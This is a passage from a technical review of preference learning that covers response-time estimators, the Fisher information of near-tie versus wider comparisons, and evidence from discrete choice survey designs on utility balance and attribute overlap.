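where Y is the choice, scored as +1 or −1, T is the observed decision time and t is the predicted mean time. Δ₀ is a rough first estimate of the utility difference, perhaps from choices alone, and Δ is the improved estimate that the training produces. The expression in brackets can also be written as Y − TΔ₀ + t(Δ₀ − Δ). If the first estimate is nearly right, the last term is small and a mistake in t has little effect.

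Sawarni and colleagues tested the method on simulated preferences with 2,000 training queries. The table compares the method with a model that learned from choices alone and with a simpler loss that uses the predicted times without the correction. Regret is the utility lost by picking the model's preferred option when the other is better.

| Barrier a | Squared error, choices only | Squared error, simple loss | Squared error, robust loss | Regret, choices only | Regret, simple loss | Regret, robust loss |
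|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 13.1 | 10.3 | 9.3 | 0.298 | 0.254 | 0.254 |
| 1.5 | 18.4 | 12.3 | 9.8 | 0.381 | 0.315 | 0.312 |
| 2.5 | 20.2 | 13.2 | 10.1 | 0.376 | 0.317 | 0.309 |

Using response times reduced regret by 15 to 18 per cent in these three cases. The robust loss gave more accurate utility estimates than the simple one, especially with high barriers, but was hardly any better for picking the right option. The correction matters more when the size of a utility difference is important, as in deciding whether a risk is worth taking.

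Another experiment used Pick-a-Pic, a collection of about 500,000 images generated from text prompts. The robust loss again did best, but a diffusion model of decision-making generated both the choices and the response times, using utilities from an existing scoring model. The data therefore followed the same assumptions as the method.

*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) studies models that infer a new person's preferences from examples in the prompt, without further training. It proves that such a model cannot adapt to every possible set of weights from choices alone, and that adding response times removes this limit if people follow a diffusion model. *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data* (Echenique, Fallah and Jordan, 2025) offers an estimation method that also works with other accounts of how people decide.

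#### Using only the order of response times

*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) makes the weaker assumption that faster answers indicate stronger preferences when other conditions are similar. It groups the comparisons, for example by annotator, and ranks each group from the fastest answer to the slowest. If someone answered three queries in 1.2, 1.7 and 2.3 seconds, training encourages the model to give the first the largest utility difference and the third the smallest. Each ranking ends with an artificial item whose utility difference is fixed at zero, so to place every comparison above it, the model has to give the chosen option a higher utility than the rejected one. When a group has only one comparison, the method is the same as fitting the logistic formula to choices.

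Kaufmann and colleagues tested this on artificial data with three different rules for generating choices and times. They gave each group its own overall speed, as if some annotators were naturally slower than others. ResponseRank matched a model trained on choices alone while using 61 to 83 per cent of the data. The benefit disappeared when they shuffled the response times, so it came from the times. Their experiment with language models ranked comparisons by how far annotators agreed instead of by response time. It supports using rankings but doesn't test whether response times indicate how strongly someone prefers one chatbot answer to another.

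### Other reasons for a slow answer

*Beyond Labels* (Martín-Urcelay, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured people's response times and found no sign that harder queries took longer. Participants saw sets of two to eight words. In one task, they picked the most positive word and labelled it as positive or negative. In the other, they ranked all the words and marked where the positive ones ended. After attention checks, the data included 1,648 answers from 83 people in the first task and 1,256 answers from 63 people in the second.

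Increasing the number of words from two to eight raised the predicted response time from about 5 to 9 seconds for picking a word and from about 9 to 35 seconds for ranking. The researchers needed these times for a rule that weighs information against effort, and they also tested whether difficulty mattered. They expected their active learner to begin with easy queries and move on to harder ones, so they compared queries from the first five rounds with others from around rounds 200 and 1,000. After they accounted for the number of words, the stage of learning did not help predict response times (p = 0.90).

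This is weaker evidence against the diffusion model than it appears, because the researchers did not measure difficulty directly. If the later queries were no harder than the early ones, there was no effect to find. The times were also very noisy. The number of words explained only 11 per cent of the variation in the picking task, and individual times typically differed from the prediction by more than three seconds. The students in the betting study took about two seconds to make a whole decision, so an effect of the size seen there could easily have gone unnoticed. Still, the result is a reason to be cautious about using raw response times. When people have to read several items and move them around a screen, most of the differences in time may have nothing to do with how close the options are.

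Reading time poses a similar problem for comparisons of chatbot answers. If a learner treats the whole response time as decision time, a pair of long answers will look like a near tie even when one is obviously better. Sawarni and colleagues note that reading time is often treated as constant for images but may depend on the text in language tasks. They prove that their loss is not very sensitive to small errors in the assumed reading time, but assuming the same reading time for a paragraph and a page would not be a small error. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest grouping comparisons by text complexity as well as by annotator, although smaller groups leave fewer response times to compare.

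Distraction is harder to correct for. Suppose someone chooses the same option ten times, taking 2 seconds nine times and 60 seconds once because the phone rang. Their mean time is 7.8 seconds instead of 2, so an estimator that divides by the mean will make the preference look only about a quarter as strong. Ranking the times limits the error, because the interrupted answer can only be ranked slowest, however long it took. Li and colleagues warn that attention can vary in crowdsourced work, and suggest using eye tracking to filter out unreliable times. But response times are attractive partly because they are so easy to record, and eye tracking would sacrifice that advantage.

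Psychologists have used response times to argue that generous choices are more or less intuitive than selfish ones. According to *Rethinking fast and slow based on a critique of reaction-time reverse inference*, such comparisons are misleading if one kind of choice tends to involve closer options, which take longer to choose between. In the paper's own data, the difference in speed between selfish and generous choices disappeared once the analysis accounted for difficulty. The paper also examined 41 people who chose between $25 immediately and a larger sum later. They took the immediate money in 53 per cent of trials, so neither option was much more attractive overall. The average times for the two kinds of choice were 1.17 and 1.23 seconds, a difference that chance could explain.

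## When a near tie is the most informative question

In the bus example, where the feature differences were the same size, the near tie provided the most information. But a learner can often choose how far apart the options are, and people sometimes overlook a difference or answer carelessly. Any of these can move the best query away from the tie.

### Fisher information for one comparison

Fisher information measures how well a query's answers distinguish the true weights from slightly different ones. Let Y be 1 if the person chooses A and 0 if they choose B, and let p be the probability of A. The logarithm of the answer's probability is

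Y log p + (1 − Y) log(1 − p).

If the weights change slightly, the logistic formula implies that this quantity changes at the rate (Y − p)βx. The rate averages zero at the true weights, because Y is p on average. Its variance is the Fisher information:

F = β² · p(1 − p) · x xᵀ.

The last factor, x xᵀ, is a matrix of the products of every pair of feature differences. With a single feature, it is x². Information from separate answers adds up, and with many answers the variance of an estimated weight is roughly one divided by the total information, so quadrupling the information halves the typical error.

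The factor β² makes careful people's answers to near ties very informative. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) analysed 31,854 answers from 25 people who judged which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. The slope of the logistic curve, which corresponds to β, ranged from 0.45 to 2.70 across participants, so at a tie the sharpest participant's answers were 36 times as informative as the least sharp participant's. This advantage does not extend to easy queries. Doubling β from 1 to 2 quadruples the information at a tie but reduces it at Δ = 2, because the person now almost always gives the same answer. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* likewise describes the range of informative queries narrowing when people become more cautious.

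The table shows how much information one answer gives at β = 1. In the first two columns of results, the feature difference has a fixed size. In the last two, the options differ in one feature, and the learner can make that difference arbitrarily large. The two pairs of columns use different units, so the figures are best compared within each column.

| Utility difference Δ | Fixed distance | Fixed distance, differences below 1 unnoticed | Free distance | Free distance, one answer in ten a coin flip |
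|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.24 | 0 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.42 | 0.27 |
| 2.4 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.44 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.28 | 0.07 |

### Options a fixed distance apart

When the size of the feature difference is fixed, the information in an answer depends only on p(1 − p), so a tie is the most informative question. But some ties give much more information than others. For the robot user whose ideal speed is 6 m/s, 5.9 against 6.1 m/s is a tie, and so is 2 against 10 m/s. The feature differences are 40 times as large in the second pair, so each answer gives 1,600 times as much information about the ideal speed. If the robot already knew the weight on speed squared, the typical error after 100 answers would be about 0.5 m/s with the narrow pair and 0.0125 m/s with the wide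 one.

Fisher information describes only how well a learner can refine a roughly correct estimate. Comparing 2 with 8 m/s worked well for telling an ideal of 4 from an ideal of 6, but it is almost useless once the robot has narrowed the ideal down to values near 6.

To estimate several weights at once, designers commonly maximise the determinant of the total Fisher information, a criterion called D-optimality. The determinant is large only if the queries provide information about every weight. Bliemer and Rose, in *Designing and Conducting Stated Choice Experiments*, note that a query provides no information if one option is certain to be chosen, and none about a feature that is the same in both options. They use a survey about laptops to show why larger feature differences help. They assumed no prior knowledge of people's preferences, so every query counted as a tie and only the feature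 differences mattered. When they stopped requiring each feature level to appear equally often, the best design they found used the middle price and the middle amount of storage only once each in nine queries. By their measure, this design would need about 17 per cent fewer respondents than the balanced one for the same precision.

A rule that selects only for a predicted 50 per cent ignores this distance. In *Reviving The Classics*, Shen, Sun and Ton (2025) compared such a rule with D-optimal selection for choosing which pairs of chatbot answers to label. They used two datasets and answers from three language models, and took the inputs to the reward model's last layer as the features. The reward model learned more from the same number of labels with D-optimal selection, and the results were more stable. The 50 per cent rule improved most when pairs could combine answers to different prompts,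 perhaps because the answers in such pairs differ in more ways even when their predicted rewards are equal. Existing reward models supplied the labels, so the experiment does not show how well people would answer the selected queries.

### Options that can be pushed further apart

Suppose the options differ in one feature, such as price, and the learner wants to know its weight. A tie means that the prices are identical, so the learner can't tell from the answer how much price matters. The best query uses an intermediate price difference, because everyone picks the cheaper option when the difference is very large.

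With one feature, x = Δ/w, so the information about w is proportional to

Δ² · p(1 − p).

Setting the derivative to zero gives Δ(2p − 1) = 2, which holds at Δ ≈ 2.4. The person then chooses the better option 92 per cent of the time, and the occasional errors reveal the weight. If the weight were a fifth larger, the error rate would fall from 8.3 to 5.3 per cent, a proportionally large change. At Δ = 0.5 it would fall only from 37.8 to 35.4 per cent, which is much harder to detect.

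In *Anything You Can Do, We Can Do Better*, Toner, Grant-Muller and colleagues (1998) reached this figure, a utility difference of 2.4, for transport surveys and concluded that choices close to 50/50 are undesirable for efficiency. The figure was the same for two, three and four features, provided that all the feature differences could vary freely.

The number of features makes no difference because very wide trade-offs can determine the ratios between the weights as precisely as the designer likes. Only the overall size of the weights remains uncertain, and the information about it is Δ²p(1 − p) for any number of features. Forecasting how many people will switch to a new bus requires the overall size, but a robot that only has to pick a speed needs just the ratios, and a tie between very different options is better for learning those.

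Clark and Toner (1997), in *Application of Advanced Stated Preference Design Methodology*, give an example in which travellers value a minute at 2 pence. Their starting design had nine queries, with cost differences of 15 to 40 pence and time differences of 10 to 20 minutes. Optimising it moved every query close to a 92/8 split, with cost differences of 104 to 193 pence and time differences of 47 to 96 minutes. The estimated value of a minute, divided by its standard error, rose from 3.7 to 12.9. The same ratio for the cost and time weights rose only from about 1.3 and 1.4 to 2.0.

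The wider differences improved the estimate of the value of time, but the 92/8 split made the improvement smaller. If the options were tied but equally far apart in the direction that matters for the ratio, the estimate of the ratio would be about 1.8 times as precise as with the 92/8 split, since √(0.25/0.076) ≈ 1.8. The survey would still need some clearer choices, because with exact ties alone researchers could not distinguish a person who weighs time and money carefully from one who ignores both.

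Such wide differences may also be unrealistic. When Clark and Toner kept cost differences below 100 pence and time differences to at most 50 minutes, the value of time was 5.7.

#### A test with car parking

Toner and colleagues tried their method on staff at the University of Leeds. Each person made nine choices between parking options described by the cost of a permit, the time spent searching for a space and the walk to work. A conventional design went to 121 people and the new one to 152. In theory, the new design should have doubled the precision of the weights on searching and walking and raised the precision of the weight on cost by 48 per cent. After adjusting for the number of respondents, they found gains of 24 per cent for searching, 47 per cent for walking and 4 per cent for cost.

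The new design's estimated weights were also about a third as large as the conventional design's, while the implied value of a minute's walking was similar. This pattern suggests noisier answers, which is surprising because the new design deliberately made the options easier to tell apart. Toner and colleagues suggest that the design's unrounded numbers may have been awkward to compare, or that some options were so extreme that people did not take them seriously. The two groups may also have differed by chance, but the result is a reason to doubt that β stays constant when a designer changes the queries.

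### Kanninen's designs

In many surveys, most features have natural limits and only one, perhaps price, can vary freely. *Optimal Design for Multinomial Choice Experiments* (Kanninen, 2002) derives D-optimal designs that resemble standard ones but use one feature to control the response probabilities. A designer can set the other features first, then adjust the price until the better option gets the desired share of choices.

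For two options, the ideal share follows from a calculation like the one for a single feature. Suppose there are K weights, all but one of the features are at fixed extremes, and the features vary independently. The factor p(1 − p) then enters the determinant K times, once for each weight. The factor Δ² enters only once, because the designer can stretch only one feature. The determinant is therefore proportional to

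[p(1 − p)]ᴷ · Δ²,

which is largest when Δ(2p − 1) = 2/K.

| Number of weights K | Best utility difference | Best choice shares |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.40 | 92/8 |
| 2 | 1.54 | 82/18 |
| 3 | 1.22 | 77/23 |
| 4 | 1.04 | 74/26 |
| 8 | 0.72 | 67/33 |

As the number of weights grows, the best query moves towards a tie, because most of the weights belong to features that the designer cannot stretch. It never reaches an exact tie, where the determinant is zero because the answers give no information about the overall size of the weights.

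To hit any of these shares, the designer has to know the weights that the survey is supposed to measure. To get around this, Kanninen proposed estimating the weights as answers come in and using the estimates to redesign the remaining queries, according to *Possible design-induced artifacts associated with designs for discrete choice experiments* (Ribeiro, Carson and colleagues, 2016). This is close to the active learning loop.

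### Differences that people don't notice

These calculations assume that even a tiny utility difference makes the better option slightly more likely to be chosen. Suppose instead that a person notices only differences of at least 1 and otherwise flips a coin. Below that threshold, changing the weights slightly does not change the probability of either answer, so the information is zero. With a fixed feature distance, the best query is just beyond the threshold, where the information is 0.20. If the learner can move the options apart freely, the best difference is still 2.4, unless the threshold is higher. In that case, the best difference is just beyond the threshold.

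A learner that assumes the logistic formula will misread random answers. Suppose the robot asks 100 times about 4.9 against 5.1 m/s, and the user, who cannot see any difference, chooses each speed 50 times. Under the formula, an even split means the user is indifferent, which would put the ideal speed at 5 m/s, halfway between the options. If the robot knew the weight on speed squared, it would calculate a typical error of 0.5 m/s. If the true ideal is 6 m/s, the estimate is two typical errors away, and more answers will make the robot more confident in the wrong speed.

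Xing distinguishes comparisons that are hard because the options are close in value from those that are hard because an important difference is hidden. For example, one chatbot answer may be fluent but subtly misleading. If evaluators do not notice, their votes may split evenly even though careful reading would reveal a clear winner. Xing proves that such votes can have the maximum entropy of one bit and still carry no information about which answer is better. An even split alone is therefore not enough to distinguish a near tie from a difference that evaluators overlooked.

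### Careless answers

People also make mistakes that have nothing to do with the options, such as clicking without reading. If one answer in ten is a coin flip, the person chooses the better option with probability

p = 0.05 + 0.9s,

where s is the probability that the logistic formula gives. The information about Δ becomes

[0.9 · s(1 − s)]² / [p(1 − p)].

If the feature distance can vary, multiplying this by Δ² moves the peak from Δ = 2.4 to about 2 and lowers its height from 0.44 to 0.27. If the distance is fixed, a tie is still the most informative question, but its information falls from 0.25 to 0.20.

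Carelessness removes a larger share of the information from easy queries, 77 per cent at Δ = 4 compared with 19 per cent at a tie. Choosing the worse option at Δ = 4 would be strong evidence that the utility difference is smaller than the learner thought, except that the person may not have been paying attention. So if people lapse equally often on every query, occasional carelessness is a reason to ask slightly harder questions. That would change if harder questions made people more careless.

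### Asking the same question again

A learner could also ask about a near tie repeatedly and go with the majority. At Δ = 0.5, each answer is right about 62 per cent of the time. The learner needs about 43 independent answers for the majority to be right 95 per cent of the time, the same accuracy as a single answer at Δ = 3. Halving the utility difference to 0.25 raises the number of answers needed to about 170.

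If the learner stops as soon as one option is six answers ahead, it achieves the same reliability at Δ = 0.5 with fewer answers, about 22 on average. Xing also derives a lower bound on the number of answers needed to decide which of two options is better, for tests that fix this number in advance and know the size of the difference. For Δ = 0.5 and an error rate of 5 per cent, the bound is 14 answers. The true minimum may be higher, but even 14 is a lot of questions to ask about two options that the person finds almost equally good.

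Repeating a query is also a poor way to learn the weights. Forty-three answers to the same query provide information about only one combination of the weights, whereas 43 different near ties could provide a similar amount in total, spread across all the weights.

The figure of 43 also depends on each answer being a fresh judgment, and someone who remembers their first answer may repeat it. If the person cannot perceive the difference at all, the majority answer will be right only half the time, however often the learner asks.

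## Near-equal options in survey design

A discrete choice experiment is a survey in which people answer a series of choice tasks designed by a researcher. Health economists use these surveys to learn, for example, how many years of life people would give up to avoid severe pain. The researcher can use only a small number of the possible tasks. Mulhern, Bansback and colleagues (2017), in *Using Discrete Choice Experiments with duration to model EQ-5D-5L health state preferences*, asked people to imagine living with one of 3,125 combinations of health problems for one of six lengths of time. That makes 18,750 possible descriptions and more than 175 million possible pairs, of which each person answered ten.

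Designers often choose the tasks by D-efficiency, a measure of how well a design meets the D-optimality criterion. The inverse of the total Fisher information matrix, Ω, gives the variances of the estimated weights and shows how their errors are related. For K weights,

D-error = (det Ω)^(1/K),

as *Simulation in discrete choice models evaluation* (2024) explains. If the errors in different weights are uncorrelated, this is the geometric mean of their variances. A D-efficient design has a low D-error, so the answers should narrow down all the weights jointly. When N people answer the same tasks, the D-error is N times smaller than for one person. A design with a 20 per cent lower D-error therefore needs 20 per cent fewer respondents, provided that people answer both designs equally carefully.

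The approach is still common. In *Preferences for AI-Enabled Health Care Technologies*, a 2026 systematic review, 13 of the 25 experiments that reported a design method used D-efficient or D-optimal designs.

### Utility balance

*The importance of utility balance in efficient choice designs* (Huber and Zwerina, 1996) describes four principles of efficient design. Orthogonality means features vary independently, so that a fast bus is no more likely to be expensive than a slow one. Level balance means each price or travel time appears equally often. Minimal overlap means the options in a task share as few feature levels as possible. Utility balance means the options are about equally attractive.

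These principles can conflict. If the faster bus always costs more, the options in each task may be close in utility, but speed and price no longer vary independently. Huber and Zwerina therefore weight each task by its expected choice probabilities, which shows when better utility balance is worth doing worse on another principle.

To predict those probabilities, the designer needs a prior guess at the weights. Designers had traditionally assumed that every weight was zero. *Discrete Choice and Competitive Reactions* (2026) points out that this satisfies utility balance only trivially, because every task then counts as a tie. Huber and Zwerina started from reasonable non-zero guesses and rearranged the feature levels to bring the options closer in utility. For example, if one bus is both faster and cheaper than the other, swapping their prices creates a trade-off. If the swap reduces the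 utility difference from 2 to zero, each answer provides about 2.4 times as much information.

Across five designs, this reduced the number of respondents needed for a given precision by 10 to 50 per cent. The reduction was smaller but still substantial when the prior guesses were badly wrong.

The calculation allows for the extra errors that people make on near ties, but it assumes that β is the same for both designs. Ribeiro and colleagues note that research on choice designs has almost always made this kind of assumption. The assumption matters because the information from a near tie is proportional to β². A 5 per cent fall in β cancels a 10 per cent saving in respondents, and a 29 per cent fall cancels a 50 per cent saving. Simulations can't settle whether β falls, because simulated respondents get confused only if they are programmed to.

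Harder tasks might also cause problems that a lower β does not describe. People may switch to a simpler decision rule, which distorts the estimated weights, or abandon the survey, which changes whose preferences it measures.

### More random answers

Louviere, Islam and colleagues (2008), in *Designing Discrete Choice Experiments*, tested the assumption with 44 experiments on two kinds of product, varying the number of features and the size of the differences between feature levels. People answered less consistently as the designs became more statistically efficient, whatever the number of features. The relationship remained statistically significant after the researchers allowed for differences in people's preferences, which can otherwise look like random error.

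Less consistent answers need not distort the weights. In 2005, Viney, Savage and Louviere compared utility-balanced, orthogonal and random designs. According to Ribeiro and colleagues, all three produced the same underlying weights, but people answered the utility-balanced tasks more randomly. A researcher could correct for that by recruiting more people, though this would use up some of the saving the design was supposed to provide.

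The British health survey by Mulhern and colleagues is more worrying. They compared three sets of 120 tasks. Two were D-efficient, one using prior guesses of zero and the other using guesses from an earlier British survey of 1,799 people. For the third, they chose pairs of health states and then set the lengths of life so that about 70 per cent of people were expected to prefer one option. That share is within the range Kanninen recommends on the basis of calculations.

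| Design | Respondents | Standard errors of the weights | Always chose the longer life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior guesses of zero | 802 | 0.021–0.025 | 16.2% |
| Guesses from earlier survey | 800 | 0.039–0.049 | 8.5% |
| Aimed at 70/30 splits | 400 | 0.021–0.026 | 9.5% |

Using the earlier survey's results roughly doubled the standard errors compared with guesses of zero, when it should have reduced them. The survey would therefore have needed about four times as many respondents to match the zero-guess design's precision. Some weights were also in an implausible order, with slight pain appearing better than none, although this difference was not statistically significant. The 70/30 design matched the precision of the zero-guess design with half as many respondents.

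The design with informed guesses contained many near ties. In 40 per cent of its tasks, the more popular option got less than 60 per cent of the choices. One of the closest splits in the survey, 52 to 48, came from the zero-guess design. Respondents chose between one year with the worst level of self-care problems and slight mobility problems, and seven years with milder self-care problems but extreme pain. People might struggle with such a choice. At the other extreme, 98.6 per cent agreed on which of two health states was better when both lasted four years.

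Mulhern and colleagues estimated that β was lowest for the design with informed guesses and highest for the 70/30 design. But if the first two designs were otherwise equally informative, β would have had to halve to double the standard errors. The earlier survey's weights may also have been a poor guide to these respondents' preferences. The estimated weights differed between the three groups by more than a change in β could explain, which complicates the comparison of β. Because there was only one design of each kind, an unlucky selection of tasks could also account for some of the difference.

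The near ties did not seem to drive people away. About 3 per cent of those who opened the survey dropped out partway through with either of the D-efficient designs. Nor did more people choose by length of life alone, though that comparison is less informative than it looks. The lengths of life differed in about six of each person's ten tasks in the zero-guess design, seven in the design with informed guesses and eight in the 70/30 design. People therefore had the fewest chances to break the pattern in the zero-guess design, so more of them would appear to follow it by chance.

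### Simpler decision rules

Random errors average out in a large sample, but the effect of a shortcut does not. If people pick the cheapest option to save effort, the model overestimates how much they care about cost and underestimates how much they care about everything else.

A survey about end-of-life care gave 525 people two sets of tasks. Eight tasks came from a more efficient design, in which each feature took only its highest or lowest level, and four came from a less efficient design with intermediate levels. In the first set, 60 per cent of respondents chose by a single feature throughout, most often by picking the cheapest care plan. A third of that group, or 20 per cent of all respondents, traded one feature against another at least once in the second set.

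Some people could have followed the same preferences throughout, even though the results look like strong evidence that the efficient design pushed them into using a shortcut. Suppose the full range of costs is worth 3 units of utility to someone, while all the other features together are worth at most 2.5. When the costs are always at opposite extremes, this person will pick the cheapest plan every time. If the cost gap shrinks to a third, it is worth only 1 unit, and the other features can outweigh it. One careless answer would also have counted as a trade-off. The experiment shows that people's apparent decision rules depend on the design, but it probably overstates how many were using a shortcut.

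Shortcuts can also make people look more consistent. If someone always picks the cheapest option, a model fitted to their answers alone will show no errors. If a difficult design makes some people answer randomly and others adopt a simple rule, the average consistency may hardly change.

Ribeiro and colleagues looked for signs of this in surveys about carbon taxes, solar panels, flights and pizza. They used 130 designs, each answered by about 50 people, and checked whether a single set of weights could explain all of a person's choices. This was more often possible when the options differed in more features, even after they accounted for how often it would happen with random answers. People could have been using simple rules, but options that differ in more features can also have larger utility differences, in which case people would make fewer errors without using any shortcut.

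Direct comparisons of efficient and orthogonal designs have produced conflicting results. Jiang, Street and colleagues (2025) describe two in *How do Design Characteristics Affect Respondent Engagement?* In India, Iles and Rose found that people choosing between healthcare providers ignored features more often with efficient designs, and the difference was larger among illiterate respondents. In New Zealand, Yao and colleagues asked about threatened species in planted forests and found that the share of people who considered every feature was highest with a D-efficient design and lowest with an orthogonal one. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the surveys may have differed in how difficult or unfamiliar they seemed, so the effect of an efficient design may depend on who is answering and what the survey is about.

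### Holding some features equal

A designer can make tasks easier by giving both options the same level on some features. Survey researchers call this attribute overlap ("attribute" is their word for a feature), and it deliberately violates the principle of minimal overlap. For example, *Analysis of patients preferences in type 2 diabetes mellitus second-line drug treatment* (2025) used eight features but included only five in each task. A note above the task listed the other three, which were the same for every treatment.

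In *Attribute level overlap (and color coding) can reduce task complexity*, Jonker, Donkers and colleagues (2018) tested overlap in a randomized experiment with 3,320 Dutch adults. Each person faced 21 choices between health states described by mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain and anxiety. For some people, the choices overlapped, with three of the five features equal. The researchers also tried highlighting the features that differed and marking worse health problems with darker shades of purple.

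| Features held equal | Presentation | Relative β | Dropped out during the tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Plain | 0.75 | 13.7% |
| None | Shades of purple | 0.76 | 9.8% |
| Three of five | Plain | 1.00 | 9.6% |
| Three of five | Differences highlighted | 1.23 | 8.2% |
| Three of five | Shades of purple | 1.25 | 7.3% |

Overlap alone raised β by 33 per cent and reduced the dropout rate by 30 per cent. Shades of purple alone kept more people in the survey but did not make their answers more consistent. Combining the two raised β by 67 per cent and nearly halved the dropout rate. The model accounts for the utility difference in each task, so the gains in β mean people answered more consistently than the change in utility differences alone would predict.

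Part of the benefit of overlap came at the start. Without it, people answered the first three tasks noticeably less consistently than later ones, as if they were still learning how to do the tasks, but there was no sign of this with overlap. Consistency did not decline towards the end in any group, so fatigue does not explain the differences.

Overlap also slightly reduced the estimated weights of the first and last features in the list. Jonker and colleagues consider this an improvement. Without overlap, people can concentrate on the most prominently placed features, but when those features are equal, people have to look at the others.

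The dropout rates make little difference to the cost of recruiting people. To get 1,000 completed sets of tasks, a researcher would need about 1,159 people to start the plain design without overlap, or 1,079 to start the design with overlap and shades of purple. The greater problem is that the people who drop out differ from those who finish. In the plain group without overlap, they were seven years older on average, and 55 per cent had a low level of education, compared with 32 per cent of those who finished. The researchers kept recruiting until they had filled quotas for age, sex and education. This keeps the sample representative in those respects, but people who find the tasks difficult may have different preferences from others of the same age and education.

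Dropout rates may also depend heavily on the sample. Jonker and colleagues mention another health survey with overlap and shades of purple that had 28 tasks, yet only 1 per cent of people dropped out. That survey used a scientific panel that paid several euros per survey, whereas their own respondents came from a commercial panel that paid less than one euro.

#### Who pays attention

The study by Jiang and colleagues suggests that overlap does not help everyone. They analysed 1,432 Australians' answers to the same kind of health questions. The questions came from designs constructed by four methods, each with and without overlap on two of the five features. All the designs used prior guesses of zero, so the experiment tests overlap, not utility balance. The researchers used a statistical model to estimate how many people considered all the features and how many ignored them all and chose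 at random.

| Method | Considered all, no overlap | Considered all, overlap | Ignored all, no overlap | Ignored all, overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generator-developed | 28.4% | 30.8% | 15.0% | 21.5% |
| Ngene software | 24.6% | 54.2% | 8.5% | 22.9% |
| SAS software | 22.3% | 49.4% | 12.3% | 17.6% |
| Bayesian D-efficient | 22.6% | 28.2% | 17.8% | 14.1% |

With all four methods, overlap increased the estimated share of people who considered every feature, but with three of them it also increased the share who considered none. The analysis may be partly responsible. Jiang and colleagues removed any pattern of attention with an estimated share below 5 per cent of people. For the Ngene design with overlap, this left only three patterns, in which people considered all five features, three of them, or none. Anyone who used one or two features had to fit into one of these groups, which could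 have inflated the estimated shares who considered all or none.

The groups seem to reflect real differences in effort. People classified by the model as having ignored everything spent a median of 3.2 minutes on the 21 tasks, compared with 6.3 minutes for those classified as having considered everything, and were more likely to say the tasks were difficult. But the model assumes that everyone who considers a feature gives it the same weight, so it may classify someone who cares only a little about mobility as having ignored it. The true share of people who considered everything could therefore be higher than estimated.

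### When an efficient design still wins

With overlap, each answer provides information about fewer features, so people must become consistent enough to make up for the loss. If all the tasks are near ties and a feature differs between the options in only two-thirds of them, the survey provides two-thirds as much information about that feature's weight. Information is proportional to β², so β would have to rise by a factor of √1.5, or 22 per cent, to compensate.

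Bridges, Prior and colleagues (2013), in *Overlap and the Efficiency of Discrete-Choice Experiments*, tested almost exactly this case with a survey about taking part in genetic research. They randomly assigned people to a design with no overlap or to one in which each of the six features was equal in a third of the tasks, and analysed responses from 504 people for each design. The estimated weights were 6 per cent larger with overlap, which suggests a slightly higher β, but the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 5 per cent smaller to 18 per cent larger, so even the upper end was below 22 per cent. The design without overlap was 1.21 times as efficient and had lower standard errors.

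The same calculation helps explain why Jonker and colleagues reached a more favorable conclusion about overlap. In their tasks, each feature differed only two-fifths of the time.

| Experiment | Information kept if β is unchanged | Rise in β needed | Rise in β observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bridges and colleagues | 67% | 22% | 6% |
| Jonker and colleagues, plain | 40% | 58% | 33% |
| Jonker and colleagues, shades of purple | 40% | 58% | 64% |

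By this measure, the benefits of overlap outweighed its drawbacks only when both designs used shades of purple. However, the calculation exaggerates the drawbacks when the utility differences are large. Two health states that differ in all five features can differ so much in utility that nearly everyone makes the same choice, and giving them three features in common often reduces that difference. Jonker and colleagues suspect that holding fewer than three features equal would strike a better balance, but they did not test this.

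Results from two surveys about HIV testing also support designs with little overlap, or at least give no strong reason to abandon them. Maddala, Phillips and Johnson (2003), in *An experiment on simplifying conjoint analysis designs for measuring preferences*, gave 353 people tasks in which either all six features could differ between the options or an average of two were equal. Overlap did not significantly improve consistency or reduce perceived difficulty or fatigue, although several results were in the expected direction. The sample was small enough that the experiment could have missed a moderate improvement. Johnson, Ozdemir and Phillips (2010), in *Effects of simplifying choice tasks on estimates of taste heterogeneity*, compared two such designs at four testing sites in San Francisco. They concluded that the statistical gains from minimal overlap outweighed any extra error in people's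 answers.

Efficient designs can also produce lower standard errors than orthogonal ones despite noisier answers, as Bliemer and Rose found in a 2011 comparison cited by Ribeiro and colleagues. Bliemer and Rose suggested that people might answer orthogonal designs more consistently because more of the tasks include an option that is better in every respect. Such tasks provide almost no information, so the extra consistency would be of little use.

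These comparisons all concern precision, which matters less as a survey gets larger. Suppose that, with 100 respondents, an efficient design estimates a weight with a standard error of 0.10 and a bias of 0.05 caused by some people using shortcuts. An easier design has a standard error of 0.12 and no bias. The efficient design has the smaller typical error (bias and random error combined), at 0.11 compared with 0.12. With 400 respondents, the standard errors halve but the bias remains, so the easier design has the smaller typical error, at 0.06 compared with 0.07.

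## Noise that changes with the choice task

When Jonker and colleagues held three of five features equal, β rose by a third. A survey that mixes easy and hard tasks may therefore have no single β that fits all of them. The heteroscedastic logit ("heteroscedastic" means that the amount of noise varies) makes the scale parameter a function of the task's complexity, C:

P(choose A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(C)Δ)).

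The weights are the same in every task, and only the noise changes. This approach also works for tasks with more than two options. Researchers estimate the weights and the function β(C) from the same answers, but they first have to decide how to measure complexity.

### Measures of complexity

The simplest measures are counts. *How many choice sets and alternatives are optimal?* (Chung, Boyer and Han, 2011) lets β depend on the number of options in each task and the number of tasks in the survey. Other researchers count the features that differ between the options, a number that attribute overlap reduces.

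According to Danthurebandara, Yu and Vandebroek (2011), in *Effect of choice complexity on design efficiency in conjoint choice experiments*, DeShazo and Fermo (2002) used five measures of choice complexity in *Designing Choice Sets for Stated Preference Methods*. The first three are the number of options, the number of features, and how much the feature levels vary between options. The other two are the average spread of levels within an option and how much that spread differs from one option to another. For example, if every feature has a level from 1 (worst) to 3 (best), a bus with level 2 on everything has no spread, whereas a bus with level 3 on price and level 1 on comfort has good and bad points to weigh up.

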